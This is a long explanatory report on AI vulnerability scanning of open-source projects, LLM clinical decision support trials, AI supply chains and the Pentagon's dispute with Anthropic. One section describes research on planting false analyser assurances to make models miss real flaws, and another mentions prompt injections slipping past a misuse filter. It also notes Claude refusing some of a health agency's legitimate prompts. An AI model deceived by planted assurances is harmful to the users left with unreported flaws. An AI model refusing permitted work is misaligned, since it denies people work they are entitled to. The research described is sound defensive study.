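Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so they had time to design patches. Nearly half of critical open-source software relies on one or two low-paid maintainers, according to *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* (Ferreira, 2026).

Maintainers were already dealing with poor reports generated with other people's models. curl closed its public bug bounty, which paid people for finding flaws, after unverified AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Reports have since improved from "mostly slop" to high quality, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Better reports can take more work, because a maintainer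 can close a nonsensical one in a minute but may need days to investigate a plausible one.

In September 2025, curl received three or four security reports a week. For several days in October 2026, it received about ten a day from all sources, and Stenberg wrote that he spent most of the week sorting them. The team could not ignore the reports because it already had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities to handle. It decided to handle flaws of low and medium severity in public, where more people could help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) described the change as part of a survival strategy for maintainers who felt overloaded. The change also lets anyone, including an attacker, read about a minor flaw before a fix exists.

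Soon afterwards curl joined OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that sends findings to projects without human review. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. curl received 45 findings, and Stenberg reported that 41 identified some kind of problem. But of the first 34 he assessed as possible vulnerabilities, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were low severity, and nine still needed a decision.

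The same batch of reports can therefore look 91% accurate or mostly useless, depending on whether the count includes ordinary bugs. Many of the reports described problems that no user had ever run into. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the curl project had joined willingly but might reconsider if the findings stayed this trivial.

Maintainers use severity ratings to decide what to fix first. Garrity found that, among findings both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The security firms agreed with Claude much more often, giving the same rating for 88% of 1,868 findings in the November data. But those findings come from the ledger, and Anthropic gives priority to reporting serious flaws, so the comparison may leave out many that the firms had downgraded. In May the firms had confirmed only 69%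 of the valid findings as high or critical. Anthropic attributes the gap with maintainers to each project's own severity rules, which Claude doesn't have when it rates a flaw.

### Companies that fix their own code

Companies can patch their own software much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, its commercial scanning product, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Opus 4.7 was a public model and less capable at this work than Mythos Preview, so a better model doesn't explain the speed.

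The customer picks a repository and starts a scan. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes how Claude gives its confidence in each finding, the likely impact and a way to reproduce the flaw. Claude then drafts a patch on a separate branch, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, nothing ships until the customer approves it. A single organisation owns the code, judges the severity, accepts the patch and often runs the software, and it can tell its employees to do the work this week. With an open-source project, Anthropic has to contact maintainers who may be volunteers, agree on a pace with them and keep the flaw secret in the meantime.

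Mozilla's experience suggests that staff and authority matter more than whether the code is open. Firefox is open source, but Mozilla pays people to work on it. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox.

The 2,100 figure can't be compared directly with the 75 serious open-source flaws patched by May. It isn't limited to serious flaws, and Anthropic didn't say how many findings the customers started with, so we can't calculate a patch rate. A patch in a company's repository may still have to reach its servers or its customers.

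### Other programmes, and checking before reporting

Claude Security's competitors include GitHub's Copilot Autofix and Semgrep Assistant. OpenAI's Daybreak programme is similar to Glasswing. Google's OSS-Fuzz, which inspired OSS Scanner, is an older service that automatically tests important open-source projects by feeding them unusual inputs.

Some newer projects aim to reduce the work that reaches maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) reports that a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies, merges duplicate reports and sends the rest in batches. By June it had processed over 20,000 findings and developed more than 2,000 patches for 500 projects, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source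 bug fixes* (2026). The Linux Foundation's Akrites has set up a shared team to respond to security problems.

Cornelißen runs a much smaller scanning service that has reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and 80% of them now have fixes. He attributes this to his service verifying each finding and including evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. He is describing his own product, and an average of eight reports per project is easier for maintainers to handle than eighty would be. Still, his result is consistent with the complaints of curl's maintainers.

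Funding for open-source security has also increased. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* reports $4 million in donations and a new $35 million fund of Claude credits. Credits can help a project draft patches, but a maintainer still needs time to review them.

### Whether faster discovery makes users safer

The wolfSSL flaw already exposed people to forged certificates before Mythos Preview found it, and those who have installed the fix are now safer. The case for searching quickly is that attackers will soon be able to search too. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. People already find some of the same flaws independently, and Garrity identified 18 flaws on the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

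The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, worries about the time between finding a vulnerability and installing its patch. A report can leak, and a published patch shows attackers which lines of code to study. Hospitals and power companies may take months to update their equipment, because they need regulatory approval or can't easily shut it down. The alliance also warns that low-quality reports could slow maintainers so much that AI makes open-source software less secure overall.

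Attackers can move fast once a flaw is public. In November 2026 VulnCheck published many flaws in OpenEMR, an open-source system for medical records, and set up decoy copies to watch for attacks. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours after they were added to the public catalogue. The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days. A clinic that installed updates once a month could have been exposed for most of that time.

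So far there is little sign of anything similar with Anthropic's findings. VulnCheck knew of 442 entries in the public catalogue that credit Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them. Garrity treats this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But attacks would also be rare if maintainers had patched the flaws in time, so we can't tell from this figure whether the warnings were wrong or the patches worked. The figure also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

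Anthropic is about to shorten its disclosure deadlines, although some maintainers want more time. According to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details after 30 days if the severity is high or critical and after 45 days otherwise, or earlier if a patch comes out. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

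Shorter deadlines make sense if an attacker is likely to find the flaw within a few months. They are harder to justify for a flaw that nobody else would find soon, especially in a project with one overworked maintainer. Anthropic also promises in its policy to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project many reports, and how well it keeps that promise may matter more than the exact deadline.

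Faster installation would help under either view. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* advises organisations to patch internet-facing systems within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available. It also recommends installing patches automatically wherever an occasional outage is acceptable, because waiting for a person's approval adds delay. That delay can leave a company open to attack, even though an approval step might have saved PocketOS's database.

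The net effect is probably positive for browsers and online services, where one company can fix a flaw and update almost everyone. It is much less certain for libraries inside routers, medical devices and industrial equipment. This can't be determined from the dashboard, because a flaw counts as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, regardless of how many people install it.

### When a scanner tells a model that code is safe

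Counts of findings leave out the flaws that a model examined and wrongly judged safe. This can happen when another program gives the model bad information. Developers often combine a model with a static analyser, which examines code without running it. The analyser may warn that a check is missing and leave the model to decide whether the warning is right. It may also report that a check is present.

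Suppose a function copies a customer's name into a space with room for 64 characters without checking the name's length. A longer name could overwrite other data, which an attacker might exploit. If the analyser wrongly reports that the function checks the length first, the model can find the error by reading the code, but it may rely on the report instead.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how often models make this kind of mistake. They ran 16,572 audits with models from four vendors, using 916 pairs of C or C++ functions, each a vulnerable version and its patched version. The models saw the code, usually with notes from an analyser. Some notes were true, but in other audits the researchers invented either an assurance that a missing check was present or an alarm that a check added by the patch was missing.

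False assurances reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. In a repeat with seven new models, false assurances again influenced verdicts more than false alarms did. True notes raised accuracy by only about two points, which could be chance.

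The models' failure resembles the omission errors people make when an automated system doesn't warn them. In a scanning programme, these misses do more harm than false alarms. A false alarm may waste a maintainer's afternoon, but the maintainer will usually discover that it is false. If a false assurance leads a model to miss a flaw, the maintainer gets no report and the flaw stays in the software. An attacker could exploit this by planting false assurances. Liu and Gao cite an experiment in which misleading information attached to code changes hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated reviewers.

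The study can't show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers wrote the false notes themselves and gave the models single functions without the rest of the program. A real analyser may give false assurances less often, and a model with access to the whole repository could run the code to see what happens.

Changing the instructions did not reliably help. The best version told the model to treat assurances as claims to verify, and it raised accuracy by 18 points at first but failed on new examples. Checking each note against the code in a separate request before the audit worked better. With one model, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points on 300 new pairs and did no harm when the notes were true. With a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Models seem able to do this checking when something prompts them to.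 In an earlier test on Python programs, one model made 337 claims about program structure, and none was wrong.

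## A model inside a clinic's record system

A model's warning about a wrong diagnosis, like its report of a software flaw, helps only if people act on it. The clinician has to see the warning in time and change the treatment, and the new treatment has to work better than the old one would have.

Some of the best evidence on how often this happens comes from Kenya, where researchers ran a large randomised trial in ordinary clinics with real patients. Penda Health operates 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma who diagnoses and prescribes independently. One clinical officer says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often without a specialist to ask. Penda's tool, AI Consult, checks clinical officers' notes as they write them.

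### From a typed note to an alert

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works. When a clinical officer fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis, and moves to another, the record system sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's model GPT-4o. It also sends Penda's instructions, which summarise Kenyan guidelines, describe the clinic's circumstances and give examples of problems at each level of severity. The model replies with a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

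Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinical officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinical officer has to acknowledge before continuing. They can then leave the record as it is or change it, and a change triggers another check.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whose blood test showed anaemia, though the clinical officer had recorded only tonsillitis. The model flagged the anaemia, and the clinical officer added it to the diagnosis. The model can't prescribe anything, so its advice affects the patient only through the clinical officer.

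### Timing, alert levels and coaching

In an earlier version, clinical officers had to click a button to ask for advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that they did so in 47% of consultations between July and September 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 of these records and found that the advice almost always matched local guidelines, but the clinical officer changed nothing in 62% of cases.

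The reviewers also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 records, and clinical officers had adopted 67 of them at least partly. The advice led officers to remove or reduce a risk in their own notes in only 118 visits, about a fifth of the visits where the notes contained one. Follow-up found no patients hurt by the harmful advice. Penda's own audit of 100 answers had found no unsafe ones. The difference between the two reviews is too large to be chance, so the reviewers probably applied different standards or looked at different kinds of answers.

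Penda then made the checks automatic and had to decide when to run them. It first considered checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinical officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it. Checking after each field solved this only for officers who wrote their notes during the visit. Some wrote them after the patient had collected the medicine, so Penda coached them to change their routine.

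The alert levels needed similar work. Early versions gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history, and flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, although Penda doesn't routinely take them. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another before the clinical officer had finished typing. Penda added the green tick because people were waiting to see whether an alert was coming. It also chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models because advice is of little use after the clinical officer has made a decision.

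Even so, clinical officers ignored many red alerts in the first month. For comparison, Penda also ran the tool for staff who couldn't see its alerts. In both groups, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then appointed colleagues to promote the tool, coached staff individually and told them how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among staff who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who couldn't.

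The tool's effect on errors also grew, from a 6% reduction in diagnostic errors in the first month to 16% afterwards, and from 4% to 13% for treatment errors. Korom and colleagues treat this as evidence that the coaching worked, and it may well have, but Penda was also fixing faults and delays in the software during the first month, and the estimates are imprecise enough that some of the difference could be chance. The model also judged whether an alert had been resolved, so a clinical officer could clear one by writing a better note without treating the patient differently.

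### Fewer errors in the notes

The 2025 study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. The 16% and 13% reductions come from their ratings of visits after the first month. The 13% reduction in treatment errors amounts to one fewer visit with such an error for every 14 visits, which implies that the physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool.

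The physicians rating the visits saw only the clinical officers' notes. Officers with the tool wrote longer notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. The largest reduction, 32%, was in history-taking errors, which are the most sensitive to how much someone writes down. Two physicians rating the same visit agreed only moderately more often than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

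When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered. Patients' reactions can also be a poor guide to the quality of care. Patients whose medication the physicians judged inappropriate were less likely than others to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had received the medicine they wanted.

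Penda's review concluded that following the model's alerts might have prevented two patients' deaths. One patient was an infant with low blood oxygen. The model had recommended oxygen in a red alert, but it is unclear whether the clinical officer saw it, because red alerts didn't reliably appear early in the rollout. The other was a young adult with chest pain. The model had flagged the danger, but the system didn't show the warning to anyone because the clinical officer was in the group without access.

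### The randomised trial

A trial designed mainly to measure patients' outcomes began four days after that study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. They assigned officers rather than patients because an officer who learns from an alert about one patient may apply the lesson to the next.

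The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, or suffering from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| The model gives a red alert | Experts rated 92% of 1,000 alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate |
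| The clinical officer responds | 20% followed the advice fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all |
| The notes record a treatment plan | The odds of a better rating were 1.71 times as high with the tool |
| A patient with a fever gets the right antibiotic decision | No detectable difference |
| Treatment fails within 14 days | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The adjustment matters because the mix of patients with and without the tool varied widely between clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without, while another contributed 90 and 585. The adjusted figure is probably the fairer comparison, but the true effect could plausibly range from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. NPR reported "a 23% decrease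 in treatment failures", but that figure is the adjusted estimate of the odds, not a drop in the number of failures.

The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the treatment failure rate, from 2% to 1%, but could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial is better evidence against a large increase in treatment failures, though it was too small to reveal much about rare, serious harms.

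### Why better notes may not mean healthier patients

Most of these patients were going to recover anyway. In NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out that much of primary care deals with illnesses that clear up by themselves. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and the tool prevented 13% of errors, as in the earlier study, failures would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%, far less than the halving the trial was designed to detect. The benefit could be larger if the tool mainly caught the most dangerous errors, but many failures presumably have other causes, which would make the benefit smaller.

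Clinical officers also didn't use some of the good advice. The expert panel thought their response to a red alert was unjustified in 72% of cases. But the panel saw only the records, and a clinical officer can have good reasons for ignoring an alert. In the earlier study, one complained that the tool gave red alerts for injections even after the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. The trial added no incentives to use the advice, whereas Penda had coached people intensively during the earlier study.

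Better notes may also leave treatment unchanged. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without, although the groups were small. Treatment of high blood pressure and malnutrition did not clearly improve either. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost, perhaps because clinical officers chose cheaper drugs.

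The comparison may understate what the tool can do. The two groups shared clinics and could learn from each other, and many people in the group without the tool had probably used the earlier button version. Two weeks is also too short to see some benefits. A clinical officer told NPR about a four-month-old boy with what looked like a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. A diagnosis like that could matter for the rest of his life without changing his result at 14 days.

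### Judging a plan after seeing the patient

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, dealt more directly with the problem of judging care from notes. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient independently and provided the treatment, so the model's advice never affected anyone's care. The physician then compared the health worker's plans from before and after the model's comments, without being told which was which.

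The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that share by less than one percentage point, which could be due to chance. Slightly fewer plans left out a needed medicine, while useless tests became more common.

Three academic physicians also reviewed the notes for 59 patients, chosen because the on-site physicians had seen serious problems in the original plan or a large difference between the two plans. The academics, who never met the patients, found errors in about 63% of the original plans and 48% of the revised ones. For the same patients, the on-site physicians found errors in about 93% and 90%, respectively.

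Much of the disagreement seems to have been about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted the health workers to do more for these patients, and the academics valued this more than the on-site physicians did. The academics had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks. But the on-site physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that the extra treatment would work or that the patients wanted it. The study can't show who was right, and the 59 cases weren't typical, but the result is a reason to be cautious about the Kenyan findings that rest on notes.

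Laboratory tests were a less subjective check. After receiving the model's advice, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and one of each came back positive. They also dropped 31 malaria tests, of which 30 would have been negative and one positive. In the positive case, the model had recommended confirming malaria with a test before starting treatment, but the health worker removed the test and kept the malaria drug in the plan.

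The health workers were also poor at telling good advice from bad. Abaluck and colleagues used a second model to sort the recommendations by whether they would move the plan closer to the physician's or further from it. Health workers followed 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second. The health workers' notes were part of the problem, since the model could advise only on what they had written down. When the researchers gave it the physician's description of the patient instead, its advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved away from the physician's plan.

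### A chatbot that sees the patient first

A clinic can also use a model before the patient sees the doctor. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Patients in two of the three groups spent about three and a half minutes answering a chatbot's questions. The chatbot then wrote a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests, which the specialist read for about 15 seconds before the consultation.

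Consultations were 29% shorter for patients who used the chatbot by themselves, averaging 3.1 minutes instead of 4.4. These patients also found it easier to communicate with the doctor, though they knew which group they were in. The trial did not measure whether their health improved.

To look for signs that doctors were adopting the chatbot's text, the researchers trained a program to distinguish the notes of patients who had used the chatbot from those of patients who hadn't. The program did little better than guessing. The two groups also had similar numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments. This is encouraging after the experiments in which doctors followed deliberately wrong advice, but the researchers had let specialists read the report only on the patient's phone, to stop them from pasting it into their notes.

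The doctors may still have used the chatbot's ideas. About 65% said it was useful for their decisions, and most of those particularly valued its suggested diagnoses. If a doctor adopted a suggestion but wrote it up in her own words, such a program might have nothing to detect. The result is also weak evidence about systems that make copying easy. AI Consult lets clinical officers copy parts of its advice into the patient's record, so some of the improvement in their notes may come from text the model wrote.

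## Supply chains: who can see, change and answer for a model's effects

Penda Health wrote its tool's instructions, ran the record system and phoned patients eight days later, so it could follow a warning from the screen to the patient. Few organisations can follow a model's output that far. More often, one company trains the model, another runs it, a third builds it into a product and a fourth buys the product for its staff, and each knows mostly about its own part.

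Suppose a lender buys a product that drafts letters to borrowers who have missed payments.

| Who | What it controls | What it usually sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, which makes the model | Training, built-in refusals, terms of use | Requests and replies, if it runs the model itself | A request, a customer's account or a whole model |
| Cloud host, whose computers run the model | Servers and access to them | Traffic, and sometimes its contents | Access to the model |
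| Integrator, which sells the letter product | Instructions, filters, tools, choice of model | Whatever passes through the product | A tool or a feature, for all its customers |
| Deployer, the lender | Which staff and records the product can reach | Its own files, and complaints from borrowers | Its own use of the product |
| Operator, an employee of the lender | Whether a particular letter goes out | The draft and the borrower's file | That letter |

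The borrower sees only the letter and may not know a model was involved. One company can also fill several of these roles. For example, Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the model it uses.

The companies that can stop the most letters know the least about each one. The provider could cut off every lender at once, but it doesn't know whether a particular borrower has already paid. The employee can look that up, but she can stop only the letters she handles.

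### What reaches the provider

To generate a letter, the product sends the provider a request containing its instructions and the borrower's details, and gets back a draft or a tool call to post the letter. The provider learns what happened next only if the product returns the result, and there may be no reason for it to do so. Without that result, the provider's record ends with a draft, which the employee may post, rewrite or throw away.

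When Anthropic studied its customers' tool calls, it found that it can be hard to tell whether a trade is real. Even a confirmation may not show this, because a practice system can return the same one as a real exchange.

Products also split work across requests. The lender's product might use one request to summarise the borrower's finances, a second to estimate the risk of default and a third to write the letter. If it sends the second to another company's model, neither provider receives all three, and each request looks ordinary. A provider could ask its customers to report what happened next, but the lender has good reason not to share its borrowers' financial details.

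If the model runs on someone else's computers, the provider may not see the requests. Anthropic can't see what the Pentagon types into Claude, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### How a change in one part alters another

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call it a "cascade" when the parts of an AI system act on one another. These parts include the model, system prompts, safety filters, search tools and a user's saved preferences. Different organisations control them, and one part can strengthen, weaken or cancel what another does.

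In one example, an employee tells their company's mental health chatbot that they are feeling overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside prediction service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a reply based on a crisis plan. The employee ends up with a formal report on file after one bad afternoon, even though each part of the system may have worked as its maker intended.

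Now suppose the prediction service updates its software to miss fewer real crises, which will usually mean more false alarms. More employees then get formal reports, although neither the language model nor the chatbot has changed. The service's tests might show an improvement. The chatbot's developer may not know about the update, so it could easily blame the language model when complaints arrive.

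The paper is an argument, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But there are real cases. In tests of Claude Fable 5.1, for example, the misuse filter passed requests to an older model, which seems to have let prompt injections succeed. A filter that suits most customers can also fail one of them. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked to make the model usable for the agency.

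Neumann and Singh want auditors to test parts in combination. They argue that a test of the model alone misses effects that arise from the combination, while a test of the finished product may reveal a fault without showing where it began. That seems right, but nobody can test every combination. Five parts with three settings each give 243, and an agent that chooses its own tools can create combinations that nobody listed. It would be more practical to fix the version of every part and repeat the tests whenever one changes, though this works only if suppliers announce their changes.

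### When many organisations share one model

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, after a dispute with the Pentagon. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, told agencies it was suspending all Anthropic models on a shared platform. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately. By the end of the following week the Treasury had no Anthropic models, the Department of Veterans Affairs had suspended access, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons had told teams to pause work that used them. Dependencies are easier to identify and replace while a model is still available, but the health department was telling staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives" on 2 March, three days after the order.

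Nothing was wrong with the model, but the case shows how one decision can affect many deployers at once. A technical failure at a provider could affect them in much the same way.

If a shared model starts to answer one type of question wrongly, the problem is harder to notice than a lost service. Each organisation may see a few odd results and treat them as isolated mistakes. The pattern appears only when someone compares results across organisations, and usually nobody is responsible for doing that.

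A second supplier protects well against losing a service. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that relying on a single model had been a mistake whether or not there was a dispute (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A second supplier protects less against shared errors, since models from different companies can make the same mistakes, as they did with invented package names.

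### Claude in military systems

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes an appeals court order that links the Pentagon's use of Claude to "various military operations". From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Systems that used Claude included Maven Smart System, run by the data analysis company Palantir.

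Anthropic supplied a finished model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, and after that it could not alter the model or shut it down. Cloud companies and the Pentagon tested the model before approving it, and it then stayed the same until a new model replaced it. A monitoring program gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the program could not block anything.

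The BBC reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon had used Claude to analyse intelligence data through Maven, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's report, adds that Claude sorted information there and that the Pentagon also used it for research.

Claude's part in choosing targets is much less clear. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the military's position that humans make the final decisions. That establishes who has the authority, but not how much the software influences the choice. If a program sorts thousands of reports and puts twenty in front of an officer, the officer can reject a bad one but can't consider a report that the program ranked too low. The NEH's acting chair also formally had the final say.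 Without records of what analysts saw and rejected, outsiders can't tell whether Claude saved the analysts reading time or largely determined which sites they considered.

Models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general chatbot platform, can do less on their own. One official told Vincent that users can't build agents on it or connect it to their inboxes, so its text has an effect mainly when a person uses it. Another official had told staff to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in.

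### The dispute over terms of use

Anthropic's terms for defence work were looser than its commercial terms. By January 2026 they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of sensitive contracts, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. After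 Trump's order on 27 February, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

The Pentagon argues that the law, not a supplier, should set the limits on military software, because officials answer to the president and the public and a supplier doesn't. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the Pentagon phone them in real time to request an exception to a restriction. A commander would understandably dislike that. The America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold or change critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

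Anthropic argued mainly from what it knew about its models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

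The two sides' stated aims were therefore closer than the quarrel suggests. If the Pentagon really didn't want to do either thing, the restrictions would have had little effect on its ordinary use. But it would still have had to accept a company's interpretation of them, possibly in an emergency. If Anthropic had dropped the restrictions, it would have had to rely on the word of current officials.

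Hegseth made the designation under two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, struck down the designation made under one of the laws. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. She relied partly on an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, which said "I think we are very close here".

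On 25 September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the decision reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

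Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic warned that companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

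The Pentagon has stopped using Claude. Michael said in September that the work on Maven had moved to other models months earlier. The rest of the switch was planned to finish by the end of August but took longer because Claude was part of several systems.

### What a contract can control

The courts disagreed partly because there are several ways a supplier might interfere with a deployed model. The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had the technical means to do so, and the government largely dropped the point. But a model can also refuse a request because of its training, without anyone at the company intervening. The commercial Claude's refusals at the public health agency were a mild example. That concern is real, though it applies to any model trained to refuse some requests,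 and the Pentagon can test for it before deployment. Lawfare concluded that the designation had serious legal problems, but granted that Claude raises some reliability concerns for the government.

Lin's ruling calls the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and no direct way to learn of a breach. Michael said that an Anthropic executive once asked a software supplier about Claude's use in an operation, and he cited that question as a reason to distrust the company. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. If a provider can't see the prompts, asking a partner is one of the few ways it can find out what its model is doing.

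If a provider discovers a breach, it can go to court or decline to supply the next model, but neither step removes the copy already running on the customer's computers. A government can also push back harder than most customers. Hegseth's announcement, for example, cut Anthropic off from other defence business but required it to keep providing its services for up to six months.

Training can limit how a model is used even where the provider has no access, because it is built into the model. But it can limit only uses that can be identified from the model's input. A table of phone locations may not show whether the phones belong to Americans, and a request to rank vehicles may not show whether the ranking will go to an analyst or straight to a weapon. The integrator and the deployer know these things because they built the rest of the system.

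A contractual limit still helps, because officials and contractors often follow terms they have signed even when nobody is watching, and a written prohibition gives employees grounds to object. The Pentagon evidently thought the two restrictions mattered, since it gave up a model that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities" rather than accept them. But a term that the provider can neither monitor nor enforce offers little protection against a customer determined to ignore it.

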